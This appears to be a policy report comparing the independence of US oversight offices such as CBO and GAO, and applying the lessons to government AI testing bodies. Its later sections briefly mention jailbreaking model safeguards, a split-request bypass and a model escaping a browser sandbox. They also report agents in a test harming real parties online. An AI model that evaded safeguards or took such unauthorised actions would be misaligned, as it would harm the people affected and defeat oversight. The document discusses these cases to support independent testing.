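The office's legal duties are stronger than its director's job security. The director approves the plans for testing major weapons, has a right to the department's records, reports to the defence secretary without anyone else editing the findings, and must send Congress an annual report. Before the department can move a major weapon from limited to full production, the congressional defence committees must receive the director's report on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective.

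The department must wait for the director's findings before it decides on full production, but it can buy the weapon even if the findings are bad, and it can buy many while it waits. Delays in testing helped postpone the decision on full production of the F-35 fighter from 2019 to March 2024, by which time the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 of them. Findings can still be decisive if the secretary of defense acts on them. In 1985 Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after it did poorly in operational tests, although the programme had already cost about $1.8 billion.

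In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous strength, and ended its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Press reports noted that the office had recently decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. The timing suggests that this decision may have prompted the cuts, but does not prove it.

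It is reasonable to argue that the armed services run too many overlapping tests and that a smaller office could concentrate on the weapons that matter most. But losing contractors is serious for a technical office, because they did much of the specialised analysis. Hegseth could shrink the office without repealing any of the director's duties. The director can still approve test plans, but may have hardly any staff left to review them.

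The office then removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). That August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, protested in a letter that openness about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons was one of the office's most important functions. Terrill also reported that the Pentagon defended the cuts to the office as a way to save money.

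Taking down a report saves almost no money, so the savings argument does not apply to this decision. Secrecy could be a better reason, since an enemy can learn from a list of a weapon's faults, but the office had for decades handled that problem by writing separate classified and unclassified versions. Congress is still entitled to the annual report, but outside engineers, reporters and most voters are not, and they were the people most likely to notice a fault that stayed on the list year after year.

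CBO's director decides what goes on its website and does not work for the people whose programmes he costs. The test office, however, is part of the department that buys the weapons, so a defence secretary who wants a programme to succeed also controls the staff, budget and website of the office that judges it.

### The Government Accountability Office

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, has by far the best protection against dismissal of any official discussed here. The term is fifteen years and cannot be renewed, so the comptroller general has no reason to please anyone to win a second term. Congress can remove a comptroller general only by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which requires a hearing and a listed cause such as neglect of duty, and which the president can veto. Congress has never removed a comptroller general by either method.

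GAO has needed that security because it has repeatedly found that presidents broke the law. It polices the 1974 rules on impoundment, the withholding of appropriated money. In September 2026 it found that Trump had illegally cancelled $810 million of spending. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, answered that GAO had become "hyper partisan". Vought has also said that GAO should not exist.

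GAO's budget was less secure than its leader's position. House appropriators proposed cutting it by almost half for fiscal year 2026, but Congress kept funding flat. The National Taxpayers Union expressed relief at this in *Comptroller General Dodaro’s Final Testimony Underscores Why Congress Needs a Strong Watchdog*. The group wants less government spending and values GAO for finding waste. An office that can point to billions in savings has defenders well beyond the people who care about congressional procedure.

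GAO turned out to be vulnerable when its top job fell vacant. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a longtime GAO official, became acting head. In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* urged Republican senators to confirm a successor while they still had a majority, because the new head would have so much influence over the next 15 years. The long term frees a comptroller general from pressure, but it also gives the parties a much stronger reason to want control of the appointment.

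Under a 1980 law, a vacancy at the head of GAO creates a commission of ten congressional leaders and committee members from both parties, which must recommend at least three people to the president. This time the commission did not meet. On the afternoon of 11 November, a federal holiday, Republican committee staff asked some Democratic offices for names by eight the next morning. *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland's Nomination as GAO Head* (2026), a letter from POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, cited reports that GAO already had the ethics paperwork for the White House's choice, Eric Ueland, before commission members could reply. Trump nominated Ueland, Vought's deputy director for management, on 16 November.

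Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for GAO, said that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the two parties had sent the president separate lists the last time. Krawzak's history of the process confirms the second point. The commission failed to agree in the late 1990s and again in 2010. But both times it had interviewed candidates over many months, and the search produced someone both sides could accept. David Walker, whom Clinton nominated, was on the Republican list, the Democratic list and Clinton's own. The Senate confirmed Dodaro, Barack Obama's nominee, without objection.

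Dodaro, Walker and the economist Steve Hanke argued in *To appoint the next comptroller general of the United States* (Dodaro, 2026) that Paul and Trump should follow the 1980 law rather than take the shortcut. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, thought the White House seemed to have followed the letter of the law, but he was less sure it had followed the spirit. The commission had no way to defend its own role. If its members never meet, the only remedy is for senators to refuse to confirm the nominee.

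At a hearing on 19 November, Ueland told senators, "I'm not here as a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody" (Bracken, 2026, *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*). He said he had told Vought he wanted the job and that they had not discussed it further. He presented his time at the budget office as an advantage, saying he had worked with every department on its financial controls and on the goal of a clean audit for the whole government by 2028. He gave GAO a "medium" grade and cited 30 unresolved problems on its list of high-risk programmes.

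Ueland does know the subject. Before joining the administration, he was the Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee. Several CBO directors had also worked for presidents, and some of them went on to embarrass their own parties. Ueland, however, would move straight from an office that GAO accuses of breaking the law to the post that decides whether to pursue the accusation. The 1974 act lets only the comptroller general sue the administration to release withheld money, and no rule requires the comptroller general to do so.

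Ueland's answers about those accusations did not help him. Before the hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, had given him GAO's impoundment decisions. POGO reported that Ueland denied involvement in "many of" the matters they covered, and that he had not reviewed the decisions because he did not want to "prejudge" them. That reason is proper for someone about to rule on a case, but it is weaker for not reading decisions that GAO has already published.

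Two Republicans had doubts. John Curtis of Utah worried that the choice was too partisan, but within a week he agreed to vote for Ueland, who had promised to protect GAO's independence. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was about to retire, remained opposed and said he could not imagine Ueland resisting "the people that put him there", according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026). Congress would struggle to enforce such a promise once the nominee was in office, because the barriers to removal that normally protect GAO from politics would also protect him.

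The committee approved Ueland 8 to 7 on 1 December, along party lines. Republicans had hoped to confirm a large group of nominees in one vote before the end of the year, but Tillis barred Ueland from the group (Heckman, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). On 4 December Tillis also refused to let the Senate speed up a separate vote. He called Ueland a "wonderful human being" but objected that nobody had consulted Democrats (Raw Story, *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush*, 2026). Republican leaders would therefore have to use some of their few remaining days on his nomination.

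If the Senate does not confirm Trump's pick to run GAO before the new Congress arrives in January with Democrats in control, the nomination lapses. Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who will take over the committee, plans to look for a candidate both parties can support. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has promised a bipartisan search (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*). Trump would still make the nomination, so the candidate would also have to be acceptable to him.

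A president has no such opportunity at CBO. A party that installed a loyalist as director there would control the post for only four years, while Ueland could run GAO until 2041.

### What required use protects

| Office | Appointment of its head | Removal | Funding | Publication | Required use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Speaker and Senate President pro tempore; four years | Resolution of either chamber | Yearly, in Congress's own spending bill | Estimates go online as soon as Congress has them | Yes, for budget points of order, though the Budget Committees can substitute their own figures |
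| OTA | Board with equal numbers from each party; six years | The board | Yearly, in Congress's own spending bill, until 1995 | Public reports, once the board released them | None |
| BLS | President and Senate; four years | President, at any time | Yearly, through the Labor Department | Fixed dates announced in advance | Yes for consumer prices, which set pension increases and tax brackets; little for the monthly count of jobs |
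| Pentagon test office | President and Senate; no fixed term | President, who must tell Congress why | Yearly, through the Defense Department | Reports to Congress; public copies removed by August 2026 | The report must arrive before full production, but a bad result does not block it |
| GAO | President and Senate, after a commission suggests names; fifteen years | Impeachment, or a joint resolution for listed causes | Yearly, in Congress's own spending bill | Most reports public | Little; agencies can reject its recommendations |

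Offices whose heads have more job security have not consistently fared better. GAO came within a few Senate votes of a hostile appointment even though its head is nearly impossible to dismiss, while no CBO director has ever been dismissed, despite having almost no job security. Balance between the parties doesn't explain much either, since OTA had the most even-handed board and Congress still defunded it.

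Required use explains more, but only in the narrow sense that people who must use an office's work have a practical reason to keep the office running. When some House Republicans tried to abolish CBO's Budget Analysis Division in 2017, House Budget Committee chair Diane Black, also a Republican, opposed them. Her committee relied on CBO's estimates to enforce budget limits. No committee depended on OTA in that way.

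The rule gives much less protection when the people who must use the work would rather do without it. Budget Committee chairs belong to Congress, which pays for CBO, and CBO's estimates give them power over other committees. A chair who weakened CBO would lose one of the main tools of the job. At the Pentagon, the required report mostly gets in the way of the department that pays for it, so Hegseth could make things easier for his own department by weakening the test office.

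Requiring Congress to use an estimate also gives a majority a reason to attack it or find a way around it, as Lindsey Graham did by changing the baseline in 2025. OTA's reports seldom provoked such fights because so little depended on them. GAO and the Congressional Research Service have both lasted more than a century with few rules that compel anyone to act on their work, so an office can survive without such rules if enough members find it useful.

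Another explanation fits the table almost as well: CBO's place in the legislative branch matters more than its role in points of order. The president or his appointees could act against BLS and the test office within a day because both belong to the executive branch. Opponents of CBO, OTA and GAO had to win votes in Congress or wait for a vacancy, though being in the legislative branch did not save OTA.

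Five offices are too few to settle the question. They are well known because the pressure on them was public, so the list would miss an office that quietly dropped an awkward study. Three of the four comparisons also involve one president within about eighteen months, so they may reflect his methods more than the offices' design. The events of 1995 come closest to a controlled test, because the same majority dealt with two congressional offices of similar cost. But OTA was slower than CBO, served fewer members and had a worse reputation among Republicans, and any of these could explain why the outcomes differed.

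## Government AI testing bodies and the legal limits on copying the appointment process

The US government's AI testing body belongs to the executive branch, like the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Pentagon's test office. In 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports. If Congress chose and dismissed the director, as it does at CBO, the president could no longer fire the director, but the Constitution would then restrict what the body could do.

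### How a government tests an AI model

An AI testing body first gets access to a model, ideally before the company releases it. Its staff then give the model tasks that could help someone cause harm, such as planning a laboratory procedure with a harmful virus or breaking into a simulated company network. They also try to get around the model's safeguards, because a refusal gives little protection if rewording the request gets past it. They compare the results with those of other models or human experts, and report to the developer, the government and sometimes the public.

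*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Those researchers can buy the cars from a dealer, but AI testers can't buy an unreleased model, so they need the developer's permission unless a law compels the developer to hand it over.

So far the US government's AI testers have relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with them since Joe Biden's presidency, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 kept the arrangement voluntary. It asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US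 AI policy toward national security*.

### Three names and two lost directors

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on Biden's instructions, placing it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

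By November 2026 the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The department had set up the body itself, so it could change the name and emphasis without a vote in Congress.

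CAISSI receives $10 million a year. CBO's appropriation is more than seven times as large, and CBO does not have to pay for experiments on the most advanced AI models.

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he was removed after four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House had only just realised he had worked there. Anthropic was publicly quarrelling with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

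If the press accounts are right, Burns lost the job because of which company he had worked for. A conflict of interest can be a legitimate reason to keep a company's recent employee from judging its products, and CBO has strict rules on financial conflicts. But Commerce did not give that reason, and it would have applied equally to his time at OpenAI.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in early November.

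### The end of public reports

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that, while the centre was changing directors, administration officials had told it to pause public reports on AI models as the government put Trump's new order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo. The centre could still test models and share the results inside government.

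Officials worried that people could use advanced models to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The order also gave much of the work to other agencies. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials thought this duplicated what the centre already did. A White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

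The security argument has some force, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. But a tester can publish how well a model performed without revealing the methods it used, much as the Pentagon's test office did with weapons. As the press described it, the instruction to the centre stopped public reports altogether.

One of the first objections came from a member of Trump's own party, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina. On 30 June he wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised the centre for exposing security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

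The centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek in autumn 2025, and Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority. An administration has little reason to suppress such a finding. A better test of independence would be an unflattering report on an American model, released while the government was promoting its developer.

In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, ABC News reported. The government was meanwhile finishing its voluntary framework for testing new models, which it also kept private. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key papers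 anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

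Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please technology companies. Others told the agency that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view has merit, because a testing body is of little use if nobody in power listens to it, and $10 million is a small sum. But CBO's history suggests caution, since Rivlin found it much harder to be candid once she worked for a president.

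The arrangement also matters because the government can now act against particular models. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Lutnick's department also houses CAISSI, so a company deciding whether to let the centre test an unreleased model has to consider that the official who oversees the centre can restrict that model's sale.

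### The British institute

Like its American counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 and is part of a government department, in its case the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. ABC News calculates that CAISI's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of the UK AISI's, which puts the UK AISI at roughly $80 million a year, close to CBO's budget.

The institute's early history supports the view that being close to power has advantages. It grew out of a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up in 2023 with £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the taskforce and then the institute, reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. That access helped him recruit researchers from leading companies and universities. Oliver Ilott, a career civil servant, was the institute's first director.

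The institute has published regularly. In May 2024 it reported tests of five models, identified only by colour, and found that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards of all five. That November and December, it and the American institute published joint tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2025 it released a report on trends across more than 30 models. It has continued to publish since the American centre went quiet.

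The legal position of the UK's AI Security Institute is hardly stronger than CAISI's. No statute requires it to publish or gives it a right to see models, so it too depends on companies' cooperation. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not concern itself with bias or free speech. He did not need a vote in Parliament. A few months earlier he had promised a law that would make the institute an arm's-length body, one step removed from ministers, but the government put off the bill.

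The comparison suggests that a testing body inside a department can publish candidly for years if ministers want it to. It does not show what would happen if they changed their minds, and British ministers could silence the institute about as easily as American officials silenced CAISI.

Parliament could fix this more easily than Congress can, because it may arrange the appointment however it likes. A 2011 law already requires the finance minister to get the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss the chair of Britain's budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility. The same requirement would work for a testing institute. In the United States, the courts have made it much harder for Congress to share control over appointments and dismissals in this way.

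### Whom Congress may appoint

Whether congressional leaders could choose the head of an AI testing body, as they choose CBO's director, depends on what powers the body has.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court limited the powers Congress can give to officials its leaders appoint. Congress had created a commission to enforce federal campaign finance law, and the Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate chose four of its six voting members. The commission could write rules and file lawsuits. The Court held that officials with such powers must be appointed as the Constitution prescribes for officers of the United States, by the president, a court or the head of a department. It allowed the commission to gather and publish information without changing how its members were chosen, because a congressional committee could do that itself.

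The work of an AI testing body that examines models and reports the results looks much like the work that commission was permitted to do, so the body's director could be appointed the same way as CBO's.

### *Bowsher v. Synar* and the power to remove

Dismissal raises a similar problem. In 1985 Congress passed a law, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, that lowered the limit on the deficit each year and required automatic spending cuts if the government was going to exceed it. CBO and the White House budget office would each estimate the deficit and the cuts needed, then send their estimates to the comptroller general, who heads GAO. He would review them and decide on the final figures, and the president then had to order exactly those cuts.

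Mike Synar, a Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, sued, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court struck down the procedure by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion rested on Congress's power to remove the comptroller general. Burger reasoned that an official whom Congress can remove will be subservient to Congress. But the comptroller general was carrying out the law, because he was interpreting it and deciding what it required the president to do. The Constitution gives that work to the executive branch, so Congress can't do it, either directly or through an official it controls.

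Justice Byron White thought this exaggerated the threat, because a comptroller general was so hard to remove that the remote possibility would hardly make one subservient to Congress. Congress has still never removed one, which gives his argument some support. But the Court rejected it, and CBO's director is far easier to dismiss.

Suppose Congress prohibited the release of any AI model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. If a tester whom Congress could dismiss decided whether a model did so, and the company then had to withhold it, the tester would be in the same position as the comptroller general in 1986. That would also be true if the tester granted licences or imposed fines. The tester could, however, publish a finding that the model gives such help and leave the decision to a department or to Congress.

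Congress divided the work this way in 1987, when it repaired the 1985 law. It gave the final calculation to the White House budget office, but CBO still published its own estimate, and the budget office had to take it into account and explain any differences. An AI law could similarly have a congressional office report on a model and require the official with power over its release to respond to the report publicly before deciding.

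This also limits how closely a testing body could copy the source of CBO's influence. A cost estimate can block a bill because of rules Congress has made for its own proceedings, which it can do without anyone's permission. Congress does not vote on the release of AI models. A congressional tester's finding could, for instance, trigger an objection to a bill that funds the government's purchase of a model, but it could not by itself stop the company from selling the model to others.

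### Removal by one chamber

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) casts some doubt on the clause that lets either chamber of Congress, acting alone, dismiss CBO's director. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the United States. The law allowed either chamber to overrule such decisions, and in 1975 the House overruled this one. The Supreme Court held the House's action invalid because when Congress changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislative branch, both chambers must agree and the president must have a chance to veto the measure.

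A dismissal changes the director's legal position. The best defence of the CBO clause is that the director works for Congress, so the change happens within the legislative branch. That argument is probably good enough, but no court has ruled on it. If the House had passed Cory Mills's resolution against Swagel, a lawsuit might have settled the question.

For a new office, Congress could avoid the doubt about removal by one chamber by requiring a joint resolution, as it does for the comptroller general. This would make the director harder to dismiss, which is an advantage if the aim is candour. The president could veto a dismissal but could not dismiss the director alone. If the testing body were inside the executive branch, letting one chamber remove its director would almost certainly be unconstitutional under both *Chadha* and *Bowsher*.

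### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The remaining option is to keep the tester in the executive branch but bar the president from firing its head without a good reason. For ninety years Congress gave the heads of many regulatory agencies this protection. It relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, from such firings.

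In March 2025 Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed a president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told the two that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned in the majority opinion that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. Members of the Federal Trade Commission exercise executive power because the commission writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The Court overruled any remaining part of *Humphrey's Executor* that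 conflicted with this reasoning.

Roberts also argued that protecting an agency from the president does not protect it from politics, because an agency that the president cannot control tends to become more obedient to Congress. CBO is a partial counterexample, since it depends completely on Congress and still publishes figures that the majority dislikes.

Two parts of the decision leave CBO and any similar office legally secure, which helps anyone designing an AI testing body. Roberts wrote that if Congress wants independent agencies "to assist it with its functions, it may do so", as long as it does not impose them on the president. He also cited the passage in *Buckley* about investigative and informative powers as an example of work that need not involve executive power.

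The decision is less clear about an independent agency outside Congress that only tests models and publishes results. The agency's lawyers could argue that it exercises no executive power. The government could reply that testing private companies' products under a federal law carries out that law. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate "against private parties", and testing a company that had volunteered would be a weak example of that. The government's argument would be much stronger if the agency could demand models from unwilling companies.

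On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It relied on the central bank's distinct history, which an AI tester could not claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the justices left open whether Congress may still protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. Earlier decisions had allowed this for some officers with limited duties and no power to make policy. The director of a small testing centre inside NIST might fit that description, but a president who dismissed the director would have a good chance of winning in the present Court.

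Congress still has weaker ways to protect a testing body in the executive branch. It can require Senate confirmation of the director, which CAISI's director does not currently need. If a commission runs the agency, Congress can set a quorum or require a supermajority for decisions, so that one party's appointees can't act alone. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules may also make an agency slow or unable to act.

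Congress can also order an executive agency to publish its findings, but enforcement is uncertain. The Justice Department argued in 1982 that Congress may not make an executive agency send it reports before the president's staff can review them. *Slaughter* gives that argument more support. Several laws nevertheless require agencies to do this, including the one governing the Pentagon's test office.

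### Three places to put a tester

These decisions leave Congress with a choice between three locations, none of which has every advantage.

| | Inside Congress | Inside a department | Independent agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing example | CBO | CAISSI | Federal Trade Commission |
| Who can dismiss the head | Congress | The department's secretary or the president | The president, if the agency has executive power; uncertain if it only informs |
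| Who can withhold a report | The director, or congressional leaders if the law lets them | The department or the White House | The agency's members, who may fear dismissal |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement, or by a committee's subpoena | By agreement, unless a law compels developers | By agreement, unless a law compels developers |
| Access to classified facts | When the executive branch allows it | Easiest | When the executive branch allows it |
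| Power to license or fine | No | Yes, if a law grants it | Yes, if a law grants it, but under the president's control |

A congressional office would offer the best protection for unwelcome findings, because no president could dismiss its director or take down its website. Being outside the executive branch is only a small disadvantage for CBO, which needs mostly budget data that agencies must supply by law. An AI tester would be more constrained, because it needs things that the executive branch and private companies control.

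A test of whether a model could help someone attack a power station may need advice from people at the NSA who know which weaknesses matter most, and some of what they know is secret. CAISI can meet with them. A congressional office could get security clearances for its staff, but the executive branch decides what cleared people may see, and it could be slow or selective when it expected an embarrassing report. CBO's wait for figures on the Iran war shows that such delays can happen even without proof of obstruction.

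Companies might also prefer to deal with a department, because a congressional office has less to offer in return. The NSA can tell a developer about threats it could not discover alone, and a department can buy the developer's product. Developers would also worry about leaks, since the 535 members of Congress might press the office for details of an unreleased model. The office could also be hacked, as CBO's email was in 2025, and its access to the most advanced AI models would attract more determined intruders.

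A committee can subpoena a company that refuses to cooperate. Enforcing the subpoena may take a vote of the chamber and months in court, and the company could release the model and its successor in that time. Compulsory access therefore works better when a department can demand it.

After *Slaughter*, an independent agency is a much less appealing middle course. An agency with power to license models would have no secure protection from the president, and one without that power would be safer inside Congress. A bipartisan commission might still make it awkward to suppress a report, since a dissenting member could describe it in public. But that safeguard depends on the president leaving the members in place, and Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission.

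The most practical answer might be to split the work between a department and a small congressional office. The department would test models, with access to secrets and perhaps legal power to demand cooperation. The office would have a right to the results, check them and publish what it safely could. CBO similarly works with data from agencies it does not control. The office would share CBO's vulnerability to delay, since a department that disliked it could send the results late.

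### What Congress has proposed

The main bills on a federal tester have kept it in the executive branch. Two bipartisan bills in 2024 would have written the existing institute into law. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, led the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, which gave the centre a different name but also put it in NIST. A committee in each chamber approved its own version, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Lutnick renamed the institute five months later.

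Establishing the centre permanently in law would have made it harder to abolish, but the Commerce Department could still have replaced its director. An instruction to stop publishing would have been unlawful only if the law had required publication.

Other senators wanted a tester with more power. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to check the largest models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require advanced models to go through a testing programme in the Energy Department. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

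None of these four bills copies CBO's appointment process. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could not do so under *Bowsher*, because its programme would decide whether companies had obeyed the law. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

Moving the tester to Congress would require a law, which the president could veto. When Nixon signed the act that created CBO, he was less than a month from resigning and in no position to fight Congress over it. A president with more support could veto the bill to keep control of AI testing, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. The companies have asked for a more modest change. In early June 2026, OpenAI urged policymakers to give the existing centre more money and support, about a week before the press reported that the centre could no longer publish.

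## Which working practices an AI testing body could copy

The Constitution limits who may appoint and dismiss the head of an AI testing body, but it barely restricts how the staff work. The head could adopt most of CBO's working practices without a new law, though some suit AI testing better than others. For example, CBO can publish the assumptions behind a hearing-aid estimate without changing retired people's hearing, but a developer who reads a test can change the model before testers see it.

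### Findings without recommendations

UK AISI already follows a version of CBO's rule. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it described itself as an evaluator, not a regulator, and said it left release decisions to developers and did not aim to designate any system "safe". It wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

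CBO avoids recommendations because they involve value judgements. UK AISI mostly cited the immaturity of the science, which had "virtually no established standards of best practice". Better tests would weaken UK AISI's reason but not CBO's, because people who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about how much risk its benefits justify.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of reporting findings without giving advice. It covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot was about to let anyone download. UK AISI called the model "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. In one set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit, while leading American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi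 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A bank's security chief and a minister could both use these results, which don't include a recommendation on whether Moonshot should release the model.

That restraint is harder to defend when the finding is alarming. Congress can compare a budget estimate with the spending limit it has already set for a committee, but few readers know whether 20 exploits in 41 tasks is a routine result or an emergency. A tester who sees an emergency and publishes only the number has arguably failed the public.

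A testing body could set thresholds before it runs its tests. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute was working on capability thresholds that "should trigger certain actions to mitigate risk", and wanted to define beforehand which test results would exceed them. Some developers already use their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company's Astra model broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met its "critical" threshold for hacking ability, which meant it needed safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and sells the model, so outsiders have to trust the company at every stage.

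A public tester could avoid that problem by dividing the work as Congress and CBO do. Elected officials would set the threshold, as Congress sets a committee's spending ceiling, and testers would report whether a model had crossed it. Here are four ways to report the result of a hypothetical test of whether a model can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Measurement | With the model's help, 12 of 40 novices planned the procedure correctly. With internet search alone, 4 of 40 did. |
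| Threshold finding | The law sets the threshold at three times the success rate with internet search. The model reaches it. |
| Warning | Users can get past the model's refusal by splitting the request in two. Companies that already offer the model to customers are exposed. |
| Recommendation | The developer should withdraw the model. |

Only the recommendation requires the tester to weigh the danger against the model's benefits. But the threshold, like a spending ceiling, makes small differences decisive. If 11 novices had succeeded instead of 12, the ratio would have been 2.75 and the model would have passed. Developers would have a strong reason to dispute a single novice's result, so a tester should publish the measurement and its uncertainty along with the verdict.

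A threshold is also of little use to outsiders who can't see it. A blog post by Goryachev (2026), *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, described the threshold in the US government's testing framework as classified. If he is right, nobody outside the process can check whether officials applied it evenly across companies.

Thresholds cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents in one of the institute's hacking tests took action against real people and organisations on the internet in July 2026. Before publishing, UK AISI alerted GitHub, the site where much of this happened, and helped it remove what the agents had left behind. A legal duty to warn would make that response compulsory by requiring the tester to tell the people at risk what the danger is. Those people would then decide what to do about it.

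CBO's rule against making recommendations could work for AI testing if an outside party set the threshold and the testing body had a duty to warn. The rule may still be difficult to keep. In October 2026 UK AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently needed, which comes close to advice. The advice may well be sound, but a developer that ignores it and then does badly in a test can accuse the institute of defending its own policy.

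### A publication date set in advance

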